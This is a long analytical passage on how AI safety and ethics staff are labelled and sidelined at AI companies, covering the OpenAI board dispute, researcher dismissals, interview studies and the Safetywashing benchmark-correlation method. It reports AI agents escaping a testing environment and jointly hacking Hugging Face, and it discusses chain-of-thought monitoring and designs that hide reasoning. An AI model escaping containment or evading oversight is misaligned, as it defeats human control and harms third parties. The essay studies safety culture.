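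The reported loss of standing is plausible, though its cause had nothing to do with AI. Bankman-Fried's fraud gave listeners an easy reason to distrust anyone whose worries came from the same circle, but it is not evidence about whether a powerful model would be dangerous. Beff Jezos had already announced e/acc six months before the scandal, which then gave accelerationists a much easier target.

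The growth of the effective altruism movement had swelled Anthropic's staff, and co-founder Daniela Amodei was married to Holden Karnofsky, who had helped build the organisation that became Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Anthropic was also presenting itself as the principled company that put safety first. Its leaders therefore had good reason to distance themselves from the name "effective altruism" while they kept hiring people who shared the movement's concerns. That too is an inference from their situation, because Hao quotes none of them disowning the name.

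### The 2023 board dispute

Before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees had been arguing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough, according to people who spoke to The Information. After the dismissal, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member who was responsible for limiting harm from the company's AI, took questions at a hastily arranged staff meeting. At least two employees asked him whether the dismissal amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". A transcript of the meeting records both phrases, which makes them among the few documented accusations by staff during such a dispute. They accuse the board of seizing power, and an employee could make that accusation regardless of their views on AI risk.

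Altman's allies added an explanation based on the directors' beliefs. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported it in a 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman (discussed in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). According to the profile, Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications specialist who helped Altman that week and later became OpenAI's top policy executive, insisted that rogue "effective altruists" had organised a coup. Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor and Microsoft board member, told Microsoft's chief executive that the cause might be "effective-altruism craziness".

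One of the directors gave a different reason for firing Altman. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported Helen Toner's claim that he had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and she denied that a technical advance had frightened them. She also said that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board after the paper he had rebuked her for, which rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's.

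Toner had an interest in making the failed decision look reasonable, but people can check a charge of dishonesty. Sutskever had sent fellow directors about 70 pages of internal messages and personnel documents, with a list of Altman's alleged faults that began with "Lying". Someone who accepted that the directors had acted out of "craziness" had little reason to read those pages. Altman attributed the criticism to his habit of avoiding conflict, especially early in his career. OpenAI later hired a law firm to review the matter. The firm concluded that he could remain chief executive, and OpenAI published no full report.

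Altman returned in less than five days, and Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats on the board. Talk of effective altruism may have made it easier to sideline them, but money explains the result at least as well. The investment firm Thrive had paused a deal that would have let employees sell shares, and suggested it would go through only if Altman came back. Microsoft announced a competing project for him. Most employees threatened to leave with him, and those who wanted to protect their jobs and payouts had reason to do so whatever they thought of the directors' philosophy.

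The following May, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned. The team worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured when it made the promise. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that it received between 1% and 2%, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He is a named insider with a direct view, and computing power is a much better measure of authority than politeness. But his complaint mentions no insults, and OpenAI could have withheld computing power simply because it wanted the chips for something else.

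### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's superalignment team, previously worked at a foundation that Bankman-Fried funded. He joined OpenAI because he thought alignment was an important problem that researchers could solve. The company dismissed him in the spring of 2024, and that June he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an unusually detailed account of his treatment.

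Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or its main technical secrets. He shared it with a few colleagues and some of the company's leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, which made the leaders very unhappy. He received a formal warning, and a human resources employee told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and that the memo was unconstructive.

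The labels in this case are "racist" and "unconstructive", and the evidence that they were used is Aschenbrenner's memory of a conversation. "Racist" shifts attention from the company's security to the motives of the person who complained about it. The objection could be fair if the memo cast suspicion on Chinese colleagues, but outsiders can't judge that without the text. "Doomer" would have suited him poorly, since he believed in rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence and wanted OpenAI to guard its work more closely.

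By his account, he had been promoted only a few months before his dismissal, and Sutskever had written in support of the promotion that the company was lucky to have him. Then a company lawyer questioned him about his views on AI progress and on whether the government should have a role in AGI. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the board crisis, when he declined to sign the employees' letter supporting Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* put the loyalty question directly under its headline.

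OpenAI told employees that it had dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking. He said the leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he and others asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for its alignment work. He also said the company told him explicitly that it would have warned him about the document, rather than dismissed him, if he had not already received a warning over the security memo.

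He conceded that he could have been more diplomatic and had probably annoyed people. The company may also have had a stricter view of confidentiality than he did, though he said sharing safety ideas with outsiders was normal there at the time. Still, if his account of the last conversation is accurate, the memo affected his punishment even though the leak was the official offence.

The dismissal ended his influence over OpenAI's security but did little damage to his reputation elsewhere. According to Fortune (2025), he published a manifesto on the future of AI two months later that went viral, and he used its forecasts as the basis for a hedge fund that grew to about $1.5 billion. Few other safety researchers will be able to gain that kind of influence with investors.

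Aschenbrenner could speak freely because he had refused to sign an exit agreement, a refusal that cost him equity worth nearly a million dollars. At that time, departing employees who broke a promise not to criticise OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, said he had signed such a promise only to keep his shares. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and the clause had embarrassed him. People who left before 2024 may therefore have kept quiet for financial reasons, even if they did not fear being called doomers. Testimony from those years also comes disproportionately from people who were willing to risk the money.

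### Altman on "traditional" safety

In the New Yorker profile, Altman gave his own explanation for why many safety researchers had left. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him as saying that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of the "traditional A.I.-safety stuff".

Altman made this remark on the record, and he has more power over OpenAI's safety staff than anyone else. It is milder than "doomer". He names no one and doesn't say the researchers are wrong. But "traditional" makes their approach sound like one the company has outgrown, and "vibes" gives them no argument to answer.

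Altman still talks about safety. In September 2026 he told reporters that OpenAI was investing more in safety, security, alignment and monitoring, and that this would allow it to keep improving its models "a lot", according to AFP's *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*. That is a respectable reason to fund the work, but it also suggests that he would prefer safety researchers whose results help OpenAI ship its next model. How employees took the New Yorker remark is unknown.

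The same profile has the most direct use of "doomer" against particular insiders. Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people with firsthand knowledge of how Altman does business. Most shared Sutskever's and Amodei's doubts about him. Some of his defenders dismissed the two men as failed rivals for his job, and others portrayed them as naive scientists or hysterical "doomers" who imagined their software would come alive and kill them. The profile doesn't name the speakers, and the interviewees included investors, competitors and household guests as well as OpenAI employees, so it is unclear whether any colleague used the word.

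The word "doomer" in that passage doesn't answer Sutskever's and Amodei's accusations that Altman had deceived people, neither of which depends on software coming alive. Amodei complained, for example, that Altman had denied that a provision in the company's contract with Microsoft existed until Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

### Jasmine Sun's counter-evidence

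Jasmine Sun, a writer who interviews AI researchers in San Francisco and goes to their parties, thinks "doomer" does less harm inside the leading AI laboratories than outside them. She had written on Substack that it was the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. When an interviewer from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, asked about this in 2026, Sun said she had mostly been thinking of start-ups and their investors. She said the claim was less true of the laboratories because many of the people others call doomers work there.

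She explained that start-up founders and investors tend to believe technological progress makes people richer and freer. To them, someone who would slow it down because of a hypothetical catastrophe seems timid and hostile to the future, the kind of person who would have blocked the Industrial Revolution and left everybody on the farm.

Researchers in the labs have different incentives. Sun said that most people who work on making models more capable also care whether their models are aligned, and that an unaligned model is hard to sell. Safety research has its own funders and professional networks. Some of the most admired scientists in the field, such as Geoffrey Hinton, are among the most worried, which gives the subject prestige. Safety researchers may face some mockery from Marc Andreessen, but the technical people around them still respect them.

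Sun also found that it was "not an uncommon belief" among lab researchers that AI has something like a 10% chance of killing everybody. A label does little to mark people as outsiders when many insiders hold the view it describes. She suggested that an executive who cares little about safety may pretend otherwise to hire the best researchers, who do care about it. In that case, worrying about AI raises a researcher's standing during recruitment, though perhaps not afterward.

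Sun's evidence is better than most because she has talked at length with people at several companies who had no need to impress the public. But the conversations were off the record, some were with friends, and nobody else can check or count them. A researcher who enjoys her job may also overestimate how much her managers listen to her. Still, Sun was qualifying her own striking claim, which is a reason to take the qualification seriously.

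Her reasons apply best to technical work that makes a model do what its makers want. They apply less well to a researcher who thinks a release should wait three months, because customers dislike late models as well as unaligned ones. So safety researchers may have high status as scientists and still lose most arguments about release dates.

Sun worries about how the insult affects young people choosing careers. She sees a fashion for what she calls vice signalling, in which start-ups show their daring by advertising something that sounds bad. Her examples are Mechanize, whose founders say they want to automate all labour, and Cluely, whose slogan is "Cheat on everything". She fears that if careful work looks "doomery" by comparison, impressionable people who might have gone into safety will choose something else. They would not appear in any record of a company's disputes, because they never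 joined its safety team.

This is plausible, but Sun's concrete evidence about careers concerns money. A friend of hers, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said about half of her cohort was graduating early to take jobs at AI laboratories. Young workers told Sun they wanted a financial stake in AI in case they ended up in a "permanent underclass" after machines took most jobs. None of this shows anyone avoiding safety work because of an insult. A test would have to ask students who considered safety work why they rejected it, and compare how often they mention pay, the difficulty of getting hired and what their friends would think.

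She worries more about people outside the labs. Journalists and policy researchers who take existential risk seriously earn less than lab staff and have fewer sympathetic colleagues. She said the belief is low-status in both professions, and that some senior editors dismiss reporters on an AI journalism fellowship as shills for Anthropic. In Washington, Andreessen and David Sacks have tied "doomer" to "woke" attempts to regulate technology, which makes it a very effective insult among Republicans. This could eventually affect safety staff too. An employee who loses an argument at work needs independent researchers and reporters who can judge whether the employee was right, and the insult makes those people easier to ignore.

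### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their testing environment, and hundreds of them worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal records and showed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved.

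On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and wrote that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He said that incidents such as the hack had increased his fear that companies could not control what they were building. He described his decision as mostly gradual and emotional, until something "snapped".

The best evidence of how colleagues reacted comes from The New York Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, whose reporters saw messages in an Anthropic company chat. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote. Another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and that this was a good thing. At least some people at Anthropic shared his view and had been saying so privately for some time, which contradicts any simple picture of a lone doomer whom colleagues despise.

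They don't show what the whole company thought. An employee who thought Coxon was hysterical might have kept quiet that week, for the same reason that worried employees elsewhere may have kept quiet before it. Anthropic is also where one would most expect agreement, because its founders left OpenAI partly over this subject. Coxon's standing before and after is hard to compare because he gained worldwide attention just as he gave up any say in Anthropic's decisions.

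Other employees soon spoke under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on the day of Coxon's resignation that he put the risk of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everybody. The reporters do not mention anyone punishing them for it.

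### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak were known for their work on reading a model's "chain of thought", the notes that some models write while working through a problem, which let people check what the model is doing and why. A design that did more of its reasoning without writing it down might be more capable, but it would be harder to supervise.

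The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how the dispute developed. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a plan under which companies would avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Balesni and others then wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and had argued internally that METR needed more access.

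On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that made the model more powerful and its thinking less visible. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to an outside safety researcher, whom Balesni identified as Greenblatt. A week later the company dismissed all three in separate meetings held at the same time.

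OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for mishandling sensitive information in violation of clear policies, not for raising concerns. It told NPR that they had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was only one reason for the dismissals. In a public statement on 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It did not say what the breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private. It praised their contributions to safety and said it had "championed their voices".

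The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation. Balesni recalls hearing in his final call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says the reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, without details of what he had said or when. He calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her job and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

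None of these reports records anyone at OpenAI calling the three researchers "doomers" or "decels". The accusations against them concern trust and the handling of information. The closest thing to a label is in a post by Wang, who wrote that people at the company were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three. She did not say what the rumours were.

The three researchers' views may have counted against them, but the evidence does not establish this. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, collects their recent public statements. Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and Wang had signed a petition for the US government to slow AI development. Thezvi wrote that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, given OpenAI's record. Thezvi also allowed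 that the company might have good reasons it could not disclose. That caution is right, because many other OpenAI employees had expressed similar fears and kept their jobs. To show that the three were fired for their opinions, we would need to know how OpenAI treated employees who handled information in the same way but had never criticised the company.

In Aschenbrenner's case, as in this one, OpenAI accused safety researchers of improper contact with outsiders, and the researchers replied that they had permission or had followed normal practice. A charge of leaking can damage a researcher's authority more than "doomer" does, because it gives the company a reason to remove her, and colleagues who agree with her about AI may still believe it. The charge is legitimate if it is true, since OpenAI has valuable secrets, including some of the designs that outside safety researchers most want to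 understand. But colleagues can't tell whether it is true while the company withholds the evidence, and they may decide it is safest to avoid outsiders altogether.

Korbak said that this was already happening and that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise concerns. In a letter published on 8 October, the three researchers asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to support open discussion with outside researchers and to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors. A research leader told OpenAI's staff that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations, so the company publicly endorsed the researchers' position even though they had lost their own place in the debate.

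By late October, the promise of outside access had produced some results. Anthropic announced that METR's staff would receive nearly the same access as employees to its offices, tools and systems, with exceptions for secrets such as its models' design. OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

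### Did the incidents weaken the labels?

Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, told The New York Times that AI workers had long avoided speaking publicly because they were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme", but that there was now "a bit of a dam break". Their earlier silence is what one would expect if the "doomer" stereotype had been holding people back. The reporters' other evidence is consistent with his account. Six of the dozen employees they interviewed said workers were urging top executives to pause development. Roy Bahat, an investor, said researchers who prided themselves on being even-handed now sounded "terrified".

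However, Leahy is an activist outside the laboratories, and the change suits his cause. His explanation for the earlier silence is also only one possibility. Many employees probably became more worried because of what the agents did. If so, they were silent earlier because they had less to say, and the label may still discourage anyone whose fears go beyond hacking from speaking as much as it ever did.

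Support from the top is another possible explanation, because it is much safer to say that AI companies should slow down once the chief executive has said it. Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. But Hubinger spoke on 8 September and Kirsch on 11 September, so Amodei's essay can't explain why they came forward. Coxon's example might, because others knew they would have company once he had spoken and received sympathetic messages from his colleagues.

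Legal and commercial conditions had changed too. In 2024 Altman had disowned the threat to departing employees' shares, which made criticising OpenAI less risky. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so their employees' warnings had become important to investors, and reporters had more reason to collect them. Some of the apparent increase in outspokenness may reflect more reporting. Before the hack, Sun had described laboratories where many people shared these fears and discussed them freely in private, and the Anthropic messages are consistent with her description.

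One could separate these explanations by looking at how colleagues respond to warnings unrelated to the hack. If they now give more weight to a warning about biological weapons, for example, the label has probably weakened. If they listen only to warnings about runaway agents, the incident has changed their minds only about that risk. The September reports do not show which happened, because nearly everyone in them was talking about the same event.

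Any relief the incidents brought may have been short-lived. If Leahy is right, employees were losing their fear of seeming alarmist in September. By October, according to Korbak, some OpenAI employees were afraid to raise safety concerns at all because three colleagues had been dismissed.

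## Interview studies of ethics staff and the charge of ethics-washing

Insiders who speak publicly are unusual, since most have resigned, lost their jobs or decided to risk them. Researchers have also interviewed people who do ethics and responsible-AI work in technology companies, usually with a promise of anonymity. These people describe few insults, and more often describe colleagues who agree that a problem is important but still launch the product on schedule.

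### Ethics owners

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California, and also drew on their own longer fieldwork. They called these people "ethics owners" because companies use "owner" for the person who answers for a project across departments. Most had strong backgrounds in computer science, so engineers could not easily dismiss them as outsiders.

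Nearly all the ethics owners interviewed said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed, after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's part in the 2016 American election. Outside critics attacked the way the companies did business, but ethics owners had to respond using the companies' own methods and assumptions. Metcalf and colleagues describe three of these assumptions: the most capable people rise to the top, technology can solve social problems, and the market rewards the best solutions.

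The belief in ability affected whose judgement counted. Interviewees sometimes presented engineers as the people best placed to decide whether a possible harm was realistic, which left engineers free to dismiss it, even without calling it "science fiction". If a model finds security holes, for example, engineers can say whether it will write working attack code, but they may have no special knowledge of who would want that code or how quickly a hospital could repair its systems. An engineer who settles all of these questions is claiming authority for engineering in areas outside it, which Gieryn called expansion.

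The belief in the market also limited ethics staff. A senior leader in a research division said that an ethics process must not be a "massive roadblock that adds no value", because people don't have to follow it and would ignore it. It is fair to reject a process that adds no value, but much of the value of an ethics review goes to people outside the company, while the product team bears the delay and judges whether the review was worth it. Another interviewee said that ethics never makes money but can save a lot of it. That argument gives companies a reason to prevent harms that end in lawsuits or bad headlines, but little reason to prevent harms that nobody traces back to them.

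### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25 to find out whether companies did what their published principles promised. Most of those interviewed worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at technology companies, and four worked on machine learning without an ethics role. Ali and colleagues used a term from the sociology of organisations, "decoupling", which means that people don't follow a policy in daily practice, or that they follow it but it does little to produce the intended result.

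Interviewees mostly found product teams agreeable. Sam, who had left a large company for a nonprofit, said no one was antagonistic but everyone was under pressure to launch. Product managers controlled the time and money needed for a fairness test, and ethics staff usually could not require one, so they relied on persuasion. They often heard about a product only after its developers had trained the model, when changes were expensive. Siva, a director with no ethics role, bristled when the interviewer asked whether he had ever consulted his company's fairness team. He hadn't, and he said fairness problems rarely arose because the company was well managed. Academics, however, had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias.

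Companies settled many of these arguments with metrics. They steer by a few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and judge employees by them. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by adding friction to prevent harm. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The company would keep increasing engagement by default, so the burden of proof fell on the team that wanted a change, even though nobody had given its members a label.

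It is reasonable to demand numbers where they exist. An ethics team can measure whether a system makes more mistakes with one group of people than another. Engineers who saw such measurements asked what threshold to meet, 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed answer. The demand is harder to defend for a harm that has not happened yet. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, had been told early in his career that everything would change if a chief executive ever made an ethics measure one of the company's main metrics, known as "North Star" metrics.

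Frequent reorganisations also weakened ethics staff. James had three bosses in three months. Unless a team has a formal right to review products, it has to earn goodwill again each time its managers change.

The labels in the study are mostly ones that ethics staff avoid. Kate, a doctoral student who had held ethics roles at several companies, said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams because they were loaded. She told them she was there to help make a better product. The tactic seems to have worked for her, but it leaves out harms that don't make a product worse for its buyers. Sam said that arguing loudly for "more brakes" was risky. Dave had started the ethics work at one company but left because he expected to become its whistleblower, with no protection. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning, particularly for people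 from marginalised groups.

A few interviewees worked at companies with formal procedures, where an impact assessment early in development could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval. Those who described this usually liked it. Others wished ethics had checks like those for privacy and security. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six replies from acquaintances are weak evidence, but they don't depend on how ethics staff see themselves.

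### "Out of scope"

Outsiders can rarely watch ethics discussions inside companies, so Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, asked real teams to play a game. The 16 players were two teams from an American technology company, one from a European streaming company, and a group of activists for comparison. Each team spent an hour and a half drawing cards that combined a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or a swarm of locusts, and discussing what could go wrong. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players separately about how the game differed from discussions at work.

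The company staff said that "scope" limited what they could raise at work. Widder and colleagues call it a softer way of setting limits, since calling a concern out of scope doesn't mean calling it wrong or imaginary. This also makes the remark hard to answer. When engineers told one participant that a problem was an edge case that would never happen, she could dispute their prediction with data, but "out of scope" contains no prediction to dispute. Another participant said that when people brought up the climate impact of large language models in a large meeting, their colleagues, who had orders to use the models, went on using them.

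The limits applied even in meetings about ethics. One participant enjoyed dystopian television and science fiction and wanted to bring their themes into her work, but she said she probably wouldn't mention them in an ethical impact assessment, judging for herself that they wouldn't be "applicable".

Ruling a concern "out of scope" can be sensible, because a meeting about one feature can't settle a company's energy policy. But if there is no other meeting with people who can act on the concern, the ruling has the same effect as telling the speaker to drop it. Participants suggested that there was often no such meeting, because their job was to suggest how to build a product better, not to ask whether the company should build it.

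One woman, who had heard that she was "too negative at work", was trying to be a team player and save her disagreements for the things she felt most strongly about. People who warn less often may be more persuasive when they do, but the warnings they keep to themselves have no effect. She and others also adjusted what they said to suit their audience. One participant raised privacy with everybody in her group but discussed the loss of human jobs with only some of them. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was the one mistaken.

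Not everyone held back in front of senior colleagues. Members of one team that played the game with their manager said they could speak freely, perhaps because they all had experience in a formal ethics team.

During the game, the card "random crashes" prompted one man to tell his teammates that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. They built physical systems together and often discussed safety, but he had never mentioned it. Players spoke openly partly because what they said had no consequences. One recalled that in earlier training sessions people became defensive when discussion turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues therefore doubt that games can change products directly, though games may help employees find out who shares their concerns.

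### What the 2026 studies add

These three studies describe the industry between roughly 2018 and 2024. Newer papers mostly look at researchers, not company staff, and suggest that the disputes about whose evidence counts continue.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, such as interviews, surveys and experiments. Respondents in every discipline thought it useful, but technical researchers tended to value it less and to collaborate less with other disciplines. Some of the sharpest criticism of relying on a single score still came from technical researchers. The main practical barriers were money, time and access to participants, so prejudice only partly explains why such research is scarce. Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry.

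This finding could affect safety staff even if nobody calls them unscientific. Suppose one researcher has a benchmark score and another has interviews with 20 people who became dependent on a chatbot. If the people who decide on releases share the technical researchers' preferences, they will trust the score more, even when the interviews are better evidence about dependence. Bo and colleagues also warn against "human-washing", which would mean including human participants for show.

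In *Abstracted Away* (2026), Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, three graduate students at American universities, describe how this looks to people entering the field. They recorded 16 hours of discussion about their own experiences and analysed the notes. In one account, a data science assignment told students to delete unusual medical records before building a model of insurance risk. The students recognised people like themselves among the deleted records. The assignment included a discussion question about who would be harmed, but students still had to delete the records, and a program graded their work. Three people's recollections can't show how common this is, but they show students learning, before they join a company, that ethical reflection belongs in a separate step that changes nothing.

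Ethical concerns can also fade without any resistance. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) is about people who work on tools for detecting forced labour and trafficking, not about AI laboratories. One participant said that developers know only the technical side, and that what charities know about these abuses reaches developers through many layers of managers and technology suppliers. A warning passed through that many people can lose its force even if all of them respect the person who gave it.

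### How "ethics-washing" became a common charge

Ali and colleagues quote the journalist Khari Johnson, who in 2019 defined ethics-washing as "fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest in equitable AI systems".

Gebru made a related accusation that year in *Race and Gender* (2019), before her dispute with Google. She wrote that ethics and fairness had become "safe-to-use buzz words", and described a strategy of capturing and neutralising critics' ideas. Her main example was Amazon, which had announced a joint grant with the National Science Foundation for fairness research while selling facial analysis tools to the police. Amazon's leaders had also publicly disputed a study that found bias in those tools. She also complained that universities were opening well-funded ethics institutes that left out the people who had taken the risks.

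The legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepted much of this criticism but thought it was spreading too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she argued that companies were using the language of ethics to support self-regulation and deregulation, and that critics had responded by treating ethics itself as nothing more than advisory boards, voluntary schemes and stakeholder groups. She called the critics' response "ethics bashing". It is a mistake because people also use moral philosophy to work out whether an ethics board is a sham. Someone who says that a company has put its reputation ahead of the people it harms, for example, is making an ethical argument.

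Tafani makes the same charge in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, describing these narratives as a way for large technology companies to escape legal regulation and protect their reputations while carrying on as before. Tafani adds that people who try to think outside this framework face accusations of Luddism, so each side has a label for the other. Harcourt, a philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, wrote in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (March 2026) that most people knew the term "ethics-washing". Harcourt worries that criticism of AI can hide people's own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

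### An obstacle to colleagues, a cover to critics

An internal ethics employee can lose credibility with product managers and critics at the same time, for opposite reasons. A product manager may see the employee as a roadblock with too much influence, while a critic may see them as decoration with none.

The interviews show that answering one accusation can strengthen the other. When Kate describes fairness as product quality, product teams listen. An outside critic could quote the same words as proof that the company cares about ethics only when ethics sells. If she criticised the product publicly, critics might trust her, but her colleagues would probably stop inviting her to meetings.

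Some insiders share the critics' suspicion. A consultant told Metcalf and colleagues that what companies do to display their ethics can look like ethics-washing, and an engineer said that in some cases appearing to make an effort mattered more than results. But Ali and colleagues call the ethics-washing reading overly simple, because their interviewees sometimes got products changed. Both accounts can be true of one company, since its leaders may have created a team for show and then hired people who took the work seriously.

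The charge could reduce a team's authority if good candidates refuse to join or outside researchers won't support it in a dispute, though neither study measured this. It could also help, since a manager who fears the accusation may let the team stop something. Much depends on whether critics direct the charge at the company's decisions or at the employees. Reviewers can cite "The company launched before the review was finished" in their next argument, while colleagues who wanted to ignore them can cite "Their ethics people are a fig leaf."

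### How the "Safetywashing" paper tested the charge

Safety research faces its own version of the charge. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure part of it, asking whether tests presented as measures of safety mostly measure how capable a model is. Several of them work at the Center for AI Safety, so the criticism came from within the field.

They first gave each model a capability score. They collected results on 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and everyday reasoning, and rescaled each test to the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its position on that combination:

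capability score = (weight 1 × result 1) + (weight 2 × result 2) + … + (weight 12 × result 12)

This single number captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which lack the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. In the paper's sample of scores, a small Qwen model got −7.56 and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B got 4.85.

Next they took a safety test, arranged its results so that a higher number meant a safer model, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

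ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose, to take an invented case, that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, and ρ is 0.9, so the safety test tells us little that the capability score didn't. If the safety ranks are 2, 5, 1, 3, 4, the squared differences add up to 16 and ρ is 0.2. That test is measuring something else.

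They repeated the comparison with the computing power used in training, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models.

To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues compared the capability tests with one another and found an average of 67.5%. They treated anything below 40% as low. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability and 79.8% with computing power. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models, the figures were 62.1% and 61.5%. People had used both as measures of alignment with human preferences. Ren and colleagues also found high correlations for many tests in other areas of safety, and said it was hard to predict which tests would have low ones.

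These results mean that a company could train a bigger model, see its alignment score rise and announce progress on safety, but they don't show that any company did this on purpose. One innocent reason for the correlation is that people prefer answers from more capable models. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, because random scores would also produce one. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date, but anyone can apply the method to new tests. Ren and colleagues recommend that the makers of safety tests publish the correlation themselves.

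A good objection to the name is that if a more capable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, its users are safer, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems have fewer random accidents, but point out that the same systems could do more harm if misused. They focus on what safety research should add beyond the progress companies would make anyway, so they want to define AI safety as research goals that measurements can distinguish from general capability.

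That definition is also boundary-work, and some safety staff would lose standing under it. A researcher who finds a training method that makes a model both safer and more useful might no longer count as a safety researcher, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who define the field by its aim of reducing harm, would still count her as one. But a safety team could use the same measurement to defend itself. If a product manager says the next model will fix the problem anyway, the team can show that scores on its test have not improved with capability.

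### When the charge is checkable

People who call an ethics programme "ethics-washing" usually mean that it changes nothing and that the company runs it to look good. Whether the programme changes anything is much easier to check than the company's motive, and it matters more, because a programme that prevents harm is worth having even if its founders wanted the publicity.

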